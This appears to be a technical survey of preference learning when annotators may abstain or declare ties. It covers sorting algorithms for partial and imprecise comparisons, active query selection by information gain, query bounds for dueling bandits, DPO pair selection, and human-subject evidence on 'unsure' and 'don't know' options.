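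These are the figures for 1,000 replies with a width of 10:

| Goal | Method | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between every pair | Ask about every pair | 499,500 |
| | Merge sort for partial orders | up to 133,000 |
| | EntropySort | up to 100,000 |
| Unbeaten replies only | Fixed order | up to 10,000 |
| | Random order | about 5,700 on average |
| | Lower bound of Fan and colleagues | about 5,470 on average |

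### Incomparable pairs under forced choice

All of these methods need the annotator to report incomparability. *Decoy Bandits Dueling on a Poset* (Audiffren and Ralaivola, 2016) studies the case where the annotator must always choose, and chooses between incomparable items with equal probability. When the answers split evenly, the learner can't distinguish two incomparable replies from two very close ones, however many times it queries the pair.

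They solve this by adding decoys, which are slightly worse copies of the original items. To test A against B, the learner compares B with a degraded copy of A, and A with a degraded copy of B. If B is at least as good as A, it clearly beats the copy of A. If A and B are incomparable, both tests should still give even splits. This turns the small-improvement argument into an experiment, with a small deterioration in place of the improvement.

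If annotators pick an original over its decoy 60% of the time, settling one pair with 95% confidence can take about 1,750 queries. An annotator who can reliably say "incomparable" settles it in one. The decoy must also be only slightly worse than the original, since a badly degraded copy would lose to everything, including items that were incomparable to the original. Audiffren and Ralaivola give the example of a film shown at 32 by 24 pixels. In their simulations, an algorithm that received reports of incomparability was much faster than the decoy method.

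### "Too close to tell" is not transitive

If two replies are exactly equal in value, the learner can treat them as one, because anything that beats one also beats the other. It can't do this if a tie means only that the annotator sees no difference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave the first axioms for preferences in which the annotator notices a utility gap only when it is large enough. Suppose A, B and C have utilities 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the annotator notices only gaps above 1. Then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

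Treating such ties as equality makes errors accumulate. Suppose each of 11 replies is better than the next by 0.9b, where b is still the half-width of the indifference band. Each reply ties with its neighbour, so a learner that merges tied replies would rank the first and last as equal, although they differ by 9b.

Incomparability is not transitive either, as the pizza toppings showed, but it can produce a pattern of four replies that closeness alone cannot. Suppose the annotator prefers A to B and B to C, but abstains when comparing D with A and D with C. If closeness were the only reason to abstain, A and C would differ by more than 2b, so D could not be within b of both. At least one of the abstentions must therefore have another cause, such as incomparability.

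"Better than" is still transitive if the annotator has a fixed threshold and makes no errors, so the sorting algorithms above also work when the annotator abstains because two replies are too close to tell apart. In this case, w is the largest number of replies that all lie within b of one another.

People's answers are mostly consistent. In one experiment in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared motives in pairs and could answer "equally important". About 60% of them never violated transitivity, and the average violation rate was 4%. This rate overstates the problem for sorting. Three items have 27 possible patterns of answers, and the researchers counted 14 as violations. In six of those, as in the case above, A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. Only the other eight would break the sorting algorithms.

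### When close pairs get arbitrary answers

*Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes a more pessimistic assumption about forced choice than the weak-signal and coin-flip accounts. The annotator is always right when the utility gap exceeds b, but may otherwise give any answer, including the most misleading one. Bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps those in the wrong order, can then leave a list completely reversed. If 1,000 replies start in reverse order with a gap of b between neighbours, the annotator can judge every neighbouring pair to be in the right order, so the best and worst replies stay in the wrong order despite a gap of 999b.

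No deterministic method can guarantee an error below 2b. Suppose the annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These answers are symmetric, so the learner has no reason to favour any of the three items. If it picks A as the best, the utilities could be 0 for A, b for B and 2b for C, which gives an error of 2b.

Asking about every pair and ranking replies by number of wins achieves this error of 2b. If X is better than Y by more than 2b, X beats Y directly. X also beats everything that Y beats, since any reply that loses to Y is at most b better than Y. X therefore has more wins and ranks higher. Ajtai and colleagues achieve the same accuracy with 4n^(3/2) queries, or about 126,000 for 1,000 replies, and prove that any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of n^(3/2) queries to do so.

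Randomized algorithms can need fewer queries. Quicksort picks a random reply as a pivot, divides the others into those that beat it and those that lose to it, and sorts each group the same way. Replies in the upper group are at most b worse than the pivot, and replies in the lower group are at most b better, so no two replies end up in the wrong order by more than 2b. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2016) shows that sorting takes at most 2n·ln n queries on average, or about 13,800 for n = 1,000, if the arbitrary answers don't depend on the learner's earlier queries.

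Forced answers to close comparisons meet this condition even if they are coin flips, so a learner can rank 1,000 replies to within 2b using fewer than 3% of the pairs.

If the annotator can adapt to the learner's queries, quicksort may need to query nearly every pair. When all the replies are close, the annotator can make every pivot lose to everything else, so each round removes only one reply. *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (Trevisan, 2023) gives an algorithm that avoids this problem, using on the order of n·log² n queries and, with high probability, having an error of at most 4b. The algorithm works because random pivots fail only when many replies are close together, and in that case the learner can estimate each reply's position by comparing it with a small random sample.

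### What an honest tie would change

Trevisan notes that existing algorithms for sorting with forbidden comparisons would give a good ranking if the learner could exclude all close pairs, but the learner doesn't know which pairs are close. An annotator who honestly declares a tie whenever the gap is at most b can identify them, which takes one query per pair.

The ranking is also more accurate when the annotator reports ties honestly. Every stated preference is then correct, so a ranking that respects all of them can misorder only tied pairs, and its error is at most b instead of 2b. In the example with utilities of 0, b and 2b, the annotator would prefer C to A and call the other two pairs ties. B must lie between A and C, since it is within b of both and they are more than b apart. The three comparisons that produced a cycle under forced choice are now enough to determine the exact order.

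To find such a ranking, the learner can use a version of quicksort from Daskalakis and colleagues that puts replies into three groups: better than the pivot, worse than it and tied with it. It needs on the order of n(w + log n) queries on average, without EntropySort's heavy computation. For 1,000 replies, the options compare as follows:

| Annotator's response to close pairs | Queries | Largest misordered gap |
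|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, can adapt to earlier queries | 126,000 | 2b |
| Arbitrary, can adapt, randomized learner | order of 100,000 | 4b |
| Arbitrary but fixed in advance, or coin flips | 13,800 on average | 2b |
| Honest tie, at most 10 replies within b of one another | order of 20,000 | b |

Honest ties mainly improve accuracy here. If hundreds of replies lie within b of one another, w is large and the three-group quicksort could need far more queries than ordinary quicksort. A learner that doesn't need the extra accuracy can replace each tie with a coin flip and use ordinary quicksort.

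### How well annotators of model outputs fit these assumptions

A small width is probably the hardest condition to meet. Suppose accuracy and kindness are unrelated across 1,000 replies, and one reply is better only if it is ahead on both. The largest set of mutually incomparable replies then typically has nearly 60 members, so EntropySort's guarantee is hardly better than asking about every pair. More independent criteria make the width larger. The learner is also unlikely to know the width w in advance. Daskalakis and colleagues start with a small guess and double it whenever the sort fails, which multiplies their limit by a factor of order log w.

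The same problem arises when the learner pools annotators and counts one reply as better only if everyone agrees. Two annotators with unrelated rankings produce the same width of nearly 60. Majority voting avoids most abstentions but can break transitivity. If three annotators rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The sorting methods for partial orders also assume that an abstention always means incomparability, or always means closeness. When a learner searches a chain for the lowest reply that beats a new one, it interprets "incomparable" as "does not beat it" and moves up the chain. If the annotator abstained because they were tired, the search may move past the correct place and never return, as binary search can after a wrong answer. Placing one reply can take over a hundred queries, so even rare abstentions of this kind could misplace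 many replies. Incomparability may also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes rival views on which apparent incomparability is vagueness or a lack of knowledge, and an annotator who lacks knowledge might state a preference after learning more.

Errors on clear pairs are easier to handle. Trevisan cites a result that sorting takes on the order of n·log n queries, for a fixed chance of failure, when every answer is wrong with the same probability below one half. But that result is for rankings in which every pair can be compared, and under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of an error approaches one half as the gap between two items' scores shrinks.

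Finally, n is often small in alignment work. The usual RLHF pipeline shows annotators two replies to each prompt, which leaves nothing to sort. Even ten replies form only 45 pairs, and none of the explicit sorting limits above is lower than that. The savings matter more for large collections, such as hundreds of candidate replies to one prompt.

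## Choosing which comparisons to ask

A learner can try to ask only about the most informative pairs. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) recommends this because each comparison yields so little information. The obvious candidate is the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. Asking about that pair helps if its answer is hard to predict because the learner is still uncertain about what the annotator values, but the answer is at best a weak signal if the annotator values the two options about equally.

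*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) illustrates the conflict with a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second could be right, a learner that tries to halve the possibilities will ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart.

### Volume removal and information gain

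Bıyık and colleagues compare two rules for choosing queries. The older one, volume removal, looks for the query whose answer is expected to rule out the most reward weights. Let p̄ᵣ be the probability of response r, averaged over all the weights that the learner still considers possible. The rule picks the query that maximises

$$V=1-\sum_r \bar p_r^{\,2}$$

V is highest when all responses are equally likely. Under forced choice, annotators shown two identical options pick each one half the time, whatever their weights. Bıyık and colleagues prove that such a pair therefore always maximises V, even though the answer gives no information about the weights. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because search procedures tended to settle on other pairs first.

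The alternative is to maximise information gain:

$$G=H(r)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(r\mid w)\big]$$

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty about a response in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the response. The second is the annotator's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the learner knew the weights w. When the options are identical, the two terms are equal, so G is zero.

A small example shows how the two rules differ. Suppose the learner considers two sets of weights, W₁ and W₂, equally likely. The annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model under forced choice, and the Rao–Kupper model with b = 1 when an "about equal" button is available. (Bıyık and colleagues used the same models in their simulations.) These are the values for four possible queries:

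| Utility gap under W₁ and W₂ | V, forced | V, button | G, forced | G, button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 and −1.3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 3 and −3 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The third query is best because the learner can't predict the answer, but the annotator will find the question easy under either set of weights. Information gain ranks it first in both formats. Under forced choice, volume removal gives it the same score as a query with identical options, and when the button is available, it gives it a lower score.

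Bıyık and colleagues say that the button stops identical options from being the best query under volume removal, but this depends on the threshold b. It is narrowly true at b = 1 and false at b = ln 2, where all three responses to identical options are equally likely, so V is again at its maximum. The button therefore doesn't fix volume removal, which still ignores the annotator's uncertainty.

Measured by information gain, the button helps most on the fourth query, where the learner doesn't know whether the annotator has a preference. A tie there is evidence for W₁, and the button raises the gain by about half, from 0.21 to 0.31 bits. The forced-choice figures assume that forced answers are weak signals. If annotators instead flip a coin whenever they would have pressed the button, forced choice gives 0.64 bits for the third query and 0.18 for the fourth, so the button adds more information.

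### Tests with simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks: a simple linear system, a car driving near another vehicle, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task, they drew 100 random reward functions and simulated a user with each one. The learner chose from 500,000 randomly generated queries. The researchers measured how closely the learner's estimated weights matched the true weights in direction.

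Choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four tasks, with and without the "about equal" button. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially among the early queries, and slightly fewer than random selection. Adding the button consistently reduced wrong answers further.

The button could have helped both by sparing simulated users from wrong answers and by letting the learner infer from a tie that the gap was small. To separate these effects, Bıyık and colleagues ran another 100 simulated users with the button always available, but had one version of the learner discard the ties. Discarding them barely changed learning in the linear system but made it worse in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks, so in those three tasks the ties were useful as data and not only as a way to avoid errors.

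This result is probably the best case for ties, because the simulated users followed the same tie model that the learner assumed, so the learner always interpreted a tie correctly. Another simulation relaxed part of this assumption by giving each user a different threshold, between 0 and 2, that the learner had to estimate. The learner did worse than when it knew the threshold, but better than with forced choice. In neither simulation did users report a tie because they were tired or found the two options incomparable.

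The researchers also recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each rule, and rated how easy each one was. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also said significantly more often that they could not tell a pair apart when volume removal had chosen it. At the end of these two tasks, they preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

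These studies are good evidence that a learner can choose easier questions without learning less. They used only forced choice, so they provide no evidence about how people use an "about equal" button.

### When to stop asking

Even the best available query may not be worth the annotator's time. If c(Q) is the cost of a query, expressed in the same units as information, Bıyık and colleagues have the learner maximise G(Q) − c(Q) and stop as soon as no query has a positive value. (At exactly zero, asking and stopping are equally good.)

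They prove that this rule is optimal for a learner that values information minus cost. The learner doesn't lose by stopping too early, because information has diminishing returns here. Several queries together never provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if asked now, so if no single query is worth its cost, no sequence of them is either.

In the example above, the first forced answer to the third query provides 0.72 bits. It leaves the learner about 95% sure of one set of weights, so repeating the query would provide only another 0.16 bits. The learner should stop after one answer if a query must provide at least 0.2 bits to be worth asking, but should ask again if the minimum is 0.1 bits.

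In their simulations, the researchers gave a query a lower cost when its two options differed mainly in one feature, on the theory that such comparisons are easier to interpret. They set the overall cost level using 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others. The learner stopped close to the best point in every task. The results were similar when every query had the same cost.

The rule depends on the learner's model of the annotator. If that model treats forced answers as weak signals when they are actually random, the learner will overestimate how informative the next answer will be and may keep asking questions for too long. A developer also has to decide how much time one bit of information is worth, and the right value isn't obvious.

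Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, avoid this conversion by maximising bits per second. They timed people who judged whether words were positive or negative, then simulated annotators to find how many queries a learner needs to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying their figures gives the total time:

| Query | Time per query | Queries needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
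| Label one word | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick and label the most extreme of four words | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank and label four words | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs the fewest queries but takes slightly longer overall than picking one word. Choosing the type and size of query by bits per second reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with labelling single words. Query complexity alone can therefore be a poor guide to annotator effort when formats differ. An abstention counts as one query whether it takes two seconds or follows a minute of careful reading. However, measuring bits per second doesn't show when to stop asking queries.

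The learner's computation takes time too. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) note that participants in an earlier study complained about the wait between questions. Their learner chooses a batch of queries at once, which several people can answer in parallel. They keep information gain as the measure of a query's value because of the failures of volume removal, but require the queries in a batch to differ from one another. Otherwise, the most informative queries are often near-duplicates, and the answer to one makes the others redundant.

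### How the smallest gap limits the number of queries

Work on contextual dueling bandits bounds the number of queries the learner will need, which choosing each query by information gain does not. In this setting, a prompt arrives in each of T rounds, and the learner picks two of A possible replies. It then decides whether to ask the annotator which is better. The learner tries to keep both the number of queries and its regret low, where regret is the total value lost by not always choosing the best reply.

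Let Δ now be the smallest gap between the best reply and any other, across all prompts. Earlier, Δ was the distance from x to the boundary, but in both cases a small Δ means a close comparison. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that keeps track of every preference function still consistent with the answers so far. For each new prompt, it lists the replies that at least one of these functions ranks first. If the list contains only one reply, that reply must be the best, so the learner does not ask. Otherwise, it asks about a pair from the list.

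The number of queries is at most of order

$$\frac{A^3D^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where D is the eluder dimension, a measure of how many different cases the learner must see before it can predict the rest. This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how hard the preference functions are to fit. The learner doesn't need to know Δ. Sekhari and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order A/Δ² for any learner with the best possible worst-case regret, so such a learner can't improve on the 1/Δ² dependence.

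Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, remove the dependence on the number of replies, A, when the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Their learner queries the annotator only when its uncertainty about a pair is above a threshold, and it requires on the order of d²/Δ² queries. With ten features, that is 10⁴ for Δ = 0.1 and 10⁶ for Δ = 0.01. As before, these figures compare growth rates. Unlike the learner of Sekhari and colleagues, this one requires a rough estimate of Δ to set its threshold, which is proportional to Δ/√d.

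Both bounds become useless if close replies are common. Even a single prompt whose two best replies are almost equally good makes Δ tiny. Sekhari and colleagues therefore give a second bound that treats close prompts separately. For any cutoff ε, it replaces Δ with ε and adds a term that grows with the square of the number of prompts whose smallest gap is below ε. A few close prompts then add little to the bound, but many can still force the learner to ask in every round.

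### Could abstention replace 1/Δ² with 1/Δ?

Annotators in both papers must always choose, so the upper and lower bounds do not apply to annotators who may abstain. The results on missing and random answers suggest when a bound of order 1/Δ might hold for annotators who abstain.

If the annotator answers a comparison with gap Δ only a fraction Δ of the time but never errs, the learner again needs about 1/Δ queries, against 1/Δ² if coin flips replace the abstentions. To identify the better option with 95% reliability, it needs roughly:

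| Gap Δ | Abstention allowed, answers always right | Forced choice, coin flips instead of abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 27,000 |

Voluntary answers can be imperfect, as long as they stay reliable when the gap Δ shrinks and they become rarer. If they are right 75% of the time at every gap, a majority of nine is reliable enough. Collecting nine takes about 90 queries at Δ = 0.1 and 900 at Δ = 0.01, so the total still grows as 1/Δ.

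The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models don't have this property, so under them the rate stays at 1/Δ², as in the search for a threshold. The property also doesn't help if forced answers would have been as reliable as voluntary ones. A learner that could have collected nine good forced answers would then need 90 queries to collect the same nine.

Counting abstentions cannot replace reliable answers when the learner is comparing two fixed replies. The abstention rate can show that the replies are close in quality, but it may be the same whichever one is better. A learner searching for a threshold can compare abstention rates at different values of x to find the direction of the boundary. To use abstentions this way with replies, the learner would need related pairs on either side of the boundary, such as slightly altered versions of the same replies.

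So a bound of order 1/Δ is plausible for annotators who rarely answer questions about close pairs but are reliable when they do. Extending this argument from one pair to a full bandit problem would also require working out how the number of queries depends on the number of features, and how the learner should choose replies when most of its queries go unanswered.

### Are close pairs worth annotating in language-model training?

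Some experiments with language models appear to contradict the case for easy questions. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-3 8B with DPO, collecting new comparisons between rounds. The model wrote eight replies to each of 20,000 prompts, and the researchers annotated one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt, choosing the pair with the largest predicted difference in reward (the margin), the pair with the smallest, or a random pair. Training on the smallest margins gave the best model, and training on the largest gave the worst.

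They found the same order when they selected among prompts instead of among replies to one prompt. In one case, the model's win rate fell sharply when they added the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins after training on the other 15,000.

But the margin in this experiment is the utility gap the learner predicts, which may differ from the annotator's actual gap. The learner's predictions agreed with the annotator on only about 54% to 55% of the small-margin pairs, compared with 61% to 63% of the large-margin ones. A small margin therefore meant that the learner predicted the annotator's choice poorly, but not necessarily that the pair was hard to judge.

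The annotator was also a reward model, PairRM, whose scores the researchers treated as the truth. Its answers therefore had no random error, even on close pairs, so the second term of the information-gain formula is zero. Maximising information gain is then the same as choosing the pairs whose answers the learner is least able to predict. The result is what information gain would predict for an error-free annotator. It doesn't show that people's answers to close comparisons are worth collecting.

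The difference in accuracy between the two groups is modest, so the learner's ignorance may not be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on pairs the model already ranks confidently may cause overfitting. They also found that spending more of the annotation budget in early rounds than in later ones works better.

Ji and colleagues likewise select pairs by the learner's uncertainty. In a practical version of their method, the developer requests a label only when the model is unsure, and otherwise trains the model on its own predicted label. The resulting model scored 0.35% higher than standard DPO on a set of language-model benchmarks, using about half as many labels. The method saves queries on pairs the model is already sure about, but it does not avoid pairs that are hard for the annotator.

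To take account of both, the learner needs a model of when annotators are reliable. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, propose one in which answers are unreliable if the options are nearly identical but also if they are too different to have a common basis for comparison. Each user is a point in a space of items and prefers items closer to that point. The noise in the user's judgment of an item grows with the item's squared distance from the user. If p and q are the squared distances from the user to options P and Q, the chance of choosing P is

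$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{q-p}{\sigma_0\sqrt{p^2+q^2}}\right)$$

where σ₀ sets the overall noise.

Suppose two options lie on a line and a user is at distance 1 from their midpoint. With σ₀ = 0.3, the user picks the closer option about 71% of the time if each option is 0.1 from the midpoint, 97% if each is 1 away, and 71% again if each is 10 away. Under a model with constant noise, however, moving the options farther apart always makes the answer more reliable, so a learner would choose options as different as possible.

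The learner centres each pair on its current estimate of the user's position, so that it can't predict the answer. It places the two options along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain and searches for the distance between them that leaves the user least unsure. These choices approximately maximise information gain without evaluating every pair in a pool.

On a dataset of Reddit summaries, Nadagouda and colleagues' method learned one user's preferences about as accurately as a search through the whole pool, and chose each query much faster. They also used it to tune the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, and it gave the best results in every experiment. These experiments mostly test the search for queries. Whether people really become less reliable when two replies are very different is a separate question, and an annotator who finds two replies too different to compare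 might also want to abstain.

The method works best when the learner can create whatever pair it needs. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) shows theoretically that, when answers are noisy, learning a linear utility function from randomly drawn pairs is generally hard, but a learner that constructs its own pairs can do it efficiently. When the learner has only a fixed dataset, Nadagouda and colleagues have it select the available pairs closest to the ideal one and ask about the most informative of these.

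### Letting the learner leave close pairs undecided

A developer who only needs to choose good replies may not care which of two nearly equal ones is better. The learner can then leave close pairs undecided and avoid the comparisons that take the most queries to settle. Yinglun Zhu and Robert Nowak show how to do this in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, where the classifier may abstain but the annotator always answers.

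The developer chooses a tolerance γ, and the classifier incurs a penalty of ½ − γ for each undecided pair. With γ = 0.05, the pairs that may stay undecided are those where the annotator prefers A between 45% and 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these pairs have a utility gap below about 0.2.

For each pair, the learner works out the lowest and highest probability of preferring A that is consistent with the answers so far. What it does next depends on this range:

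- If the whole range is above or below 50%, the learner already knows which option the annotator prefers, so it doesn't ask.
- If the whole range lies between 45% and 55%, it leaves the pair undecided and doesn't ask.
- Otherwise, it asks.

A range narrower than 0.05 always falls under one of the first two cases, so the learner never has to measure a probability much more precisely than γ. Measuring to precision γ takes on the order of 1/γ² answers for a single pair. The learner therefore avoids the 1/ε² barrier in Kääriäinen's argument.

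For linear preference functions with d features, the total number of queries is of order d²/γ² times a power of log(1/ε). This label complexity is called "polylogarithmic" because it depends on the accuracy ε only through the logarithm. The saving is therefore largest when ε is much smaller than γ. A very small γ still makes the bound large, since reducing γ from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies it by 25. The bound resembles the d²/Δ² bound for dueling bandits, but the developer chooses γ, whereas Δ depends on the annotator's preferences and may be tiny.

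The guarantee compares the classifier with the best one that must decide every pair. This benchmark is essential because comparing with the best classifier that may also abstain would move the hard decision from the middle of the band to its edge. The learner would then have to find out whether a pair at 55% lies just inside or just outside the band, which again takes on the order of 1/ε² answers.

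If the developer needs a decision on every pair, they can settle the undecided ones by coin flip. This raises the error rate by at most γ times the share of pairs in the band. With γ = 0.05 and a fifth of pairs in the band, the increase is at most one percentage point.

Zhu and Nowak also prove that, with high probability, their classifier abstains only on pairs in the band. This protects the learner from the "noise seeking" that Balcan and colleagues described. Suppose annotators answer at random on a large group of close pairs. A learner that asks whenever it can't tell which option is better will never resolve those pairs, and may use up its budget on them while neglecting pairs where a mistake would matter. For any sufficiently large budget of B queries, Zhu and Nowak construct a problem in which such a learner has an excess error of at least order 1/B, while their learner reaches the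 target accuracy.

Information gain offers similar protection if the learner's model of the annotator is right. Once the learner knows that a pair is a coin flip, its uncertainty about the answer equals the annotator's, so asking again gains no information. Zhu and Nowak's learner must be able to represent the annotator's choice probabilities, or approximate them to within the target accuracy, but it needs no assumption about how many pairs are close. It can therefore tolerate both weak signals and coin flips inside the band.

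If the set of possible preference functions is finite, a variant of the algorithm removes the logarithmic dependence on ε, so the number of queries no longer grows as the target accuracy increases. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu extends the approach to neural networks and again finds exponential savings in labels when the classifier may abstain.

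## How people use an "unsure" or "no preference" option

Whether abstention saves queries depends on when people abstain and how they would have answered if forced to choose. Perception experiments offer the clearest evidence because the experimenter sets how much the two stimuli in each comparison differ.

### Undecided observers

Most experiments of this kind use forced choice and tell observers to guess when they are unsure. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue for a third answer, "undecided". Their model resembles Rao and Kupper's, but the noise is normally distributed and the two edges of the indifference band can be at different distances from zero. An observer may therefore need less evidence to answer "second" than to answer "first".

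One study refitted data from earlier experiments in which observers could choose either stimulus or say they were undecided. In one experiment, three observers each judged about 900 pairs in which only one stimulus contained a faint pattern. They were mostly undecided at low contrast and gave more correct answers as contrast rose. Wrong answers were rare at every contrast. When the same observers compared two visible patterns, they were undecided mostly when the contrasts were nearly equal.

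This supports monotonicity, the condition that people abstain at least as often on closer comparisons. It does not support steepness, which requires the answer rate to fall to zero at the boundary. In the indecision model, as in Rao and Kupper's, observers still pick a side on some exactly equal pairs, and the model passed goodness-of-fit tests for every observer in the three-answer experiments. However, the experiments had only a few observers, and they could have missed a sharp dip in the answer rate very close to equality if it fell between the stimulus levels tested.

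Some observers' bands were also off-centre, in different directions. If annotators had a similar bias against longer replies, a learner could not rely on the middle of the band to find θ*, because that method needs the band to be symmetric.

In the model, undecided observers guess when they have to choose, possibly favouring one side. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana compared the formats on 2,000 sets of simulated data, each with 880 responses, and three-answer data gave more accurate estimates than forced choice. But the researchers had programmed the simulated observers to guess when undecided. The observers' bands were also so wide that, by the model's formula, they were undecided on at least 84% of equal pairs, so these simulations strongly favour the third answer.

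Forced answers alone could not test the guessing assumption. In another experiment, two observers compared the lengths of vertical and horizontal lines. Their forced answers fitted two models almost equally well, one in which they were never undecided and one in which they were sometimes undecided and guessed with a bias. Under the first model, the data showed a well-established illusion in which orientation affects perceived length, but under the second they were compatible with no illusion. Three-answer data from the same observers ruled out the possibility of no illusion. Saravanan and colleagues describe the same problem, in which an unknown bias among undecided annotators can look like a preference.

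### Forced answers from people who are not certain

*Are you sure?* (Bedggood, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence because the researchers recorded both a forced answer and a report of certainty on every trial of a vision test. Five people aged 22 to 24 looked for a faint spot of light that appeared in one of two time intervals. They named the interval and indicated whether they were "absolutely certain". Each run had 40 trials at each of seven brightness levels, and the researchers tested four distances from the centre of vision. Participants were certain but wrong on less than 1% of trials on average.

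The detection threshold is the brightness at which people see the spot half the time. They name the right interval on about 75% of trials there, because they also guess correctly on half the trials where they see nothing. Bedggood and colleagues found that at this brightness people were certain about roughly half the spots they saw. Their model therefore predicts the following for 100 trials:

| What the observer experienced | Trials | Right answers |
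|---|---|---|
| Saw the spot and was certain | 25 | 25 |
| Saw the spot but was not certain | 25 | 25 |
| Did not see the spot | 50 | 25 |

When observers are not certain, they are right on 50 of 75 trials, or 67%. If all of these answers had been coin flips, overall accuracy at threshold would have been 62.5% instead of 75%. Uncertain answers therefore carry a weak signal on average. But in the model, they are a mixture of good answers and pure guesses, and an observer who abstained only after seeing nothing would withhold only the guesses.

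How readily people abstain therefore matters a great deal. Using the same measure of information as for missing and random answers, a trial at threshold provides:

| Format | Bits per trial |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.19 |
| Observer abstains unless certain | 0.25 |
| Forced choice plus a report of certainty | 0.31 |
| Observer abstains only after seeing nothing | 0.50 |

Even an observer who abstains too readily gives more information here than one who must always choose, although abstaining hides many answers that would have been correct. Asking observers to answer every time and also report their certainty recovers some of those answers. The last row depends on observers knowing whether they saw anything, which the experiment did not test.

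Bedggood and colleagues also simulated a test that adjusts the brightness after each response. Estimating the threshold to a standard deviation of 1 decibel took about 8.5 trials without reports of certainty and just under 6 with them. When the simulated observers made occasional errors and the test started from a poor guess, it took 16.7 trials without the reports and about 10 with them. These reductions of 30% to 40% assume that people follow the two-stage model in the first table. The human participants were young and had plenty of practice, and the researchers note that older or inexperienced observers tend to be underconfident in simple perceptual tasks.

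### The case against "don't know"

Researchers who design knowledge tests often oppose a "don't know" option because it hides partial knowledge. Someone who can rule out two of four answers would be right half the time if they had to choose. If they answer "don't know", they look the same as someone who knows nothing.

McMahon, McClain and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option*, gave two tests about autism to 396 school psychologists, speech-language pathologists and audiologists. They measured each person's guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among all wrong answers, "don't know" responses and skipped questions. The average was 57% on one test and 66% on the other, but individual rates ranged from 0 to 100%. On both tests, guessing rate predicted a person's score better than their profession, education or experience did.

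People differ in how readily they choose "don't know". McMahon and colleagues could not tell how much knowledge the option hid, because participants who chose it did not then have to answer. They could only replace these responses with random guesses, which raised the average score on the harder test from 54% to 60%. They recommend removing the option, and suggest that researchers who also want to measure certainty ask everyone for an answer and a confidence rating, much as Bedggood and colleagues did.

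Their objection matters less when the aim is to find each annotator's decision boundary. A test compares people, so a difference in willingness to guess makes the comparison unfair. A preference learner can instead estimate a separate indifference band for each annotator. The problem returns when the learner pools responses from different annotators. If the most cautious annotators judge most of the coding questions, abstentions will be common on coding even if the coding pairs are no closer than others.

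Another objection to a "no opinion" option is that it encourages low effort. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that it mainly discourages people who have opinions from working out what they are. But without the option, people who have no opinion may answer anyway, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in their review of survey research in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Krosnick's earlier work suggested that people without opinions answer because they want to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

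People probably withhold some real opinions when they can choose "unsure" and invent some when they can't. Annotators may be more tempted than survey respondents to use the option to skip the work, because comparing two long replies takes more effort than recalling a political view. One remedy is to make abstaining take as much work as answering, for example by requiring a short written reason for both. How the developer pays for abstentions also affects this temptation.

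### Ties in preference datasets

Preference datasets differ in whether annotators can declare a tie. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues offered both "tie" and "can't tell". A later dataset, MultiPref, includes ties and records whether each preference is clear or slight. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons collected with no tie option. Annotators had to call one reply "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or say that neither was valid. The researchers removed any comparison that at least one annotator marked "neither".

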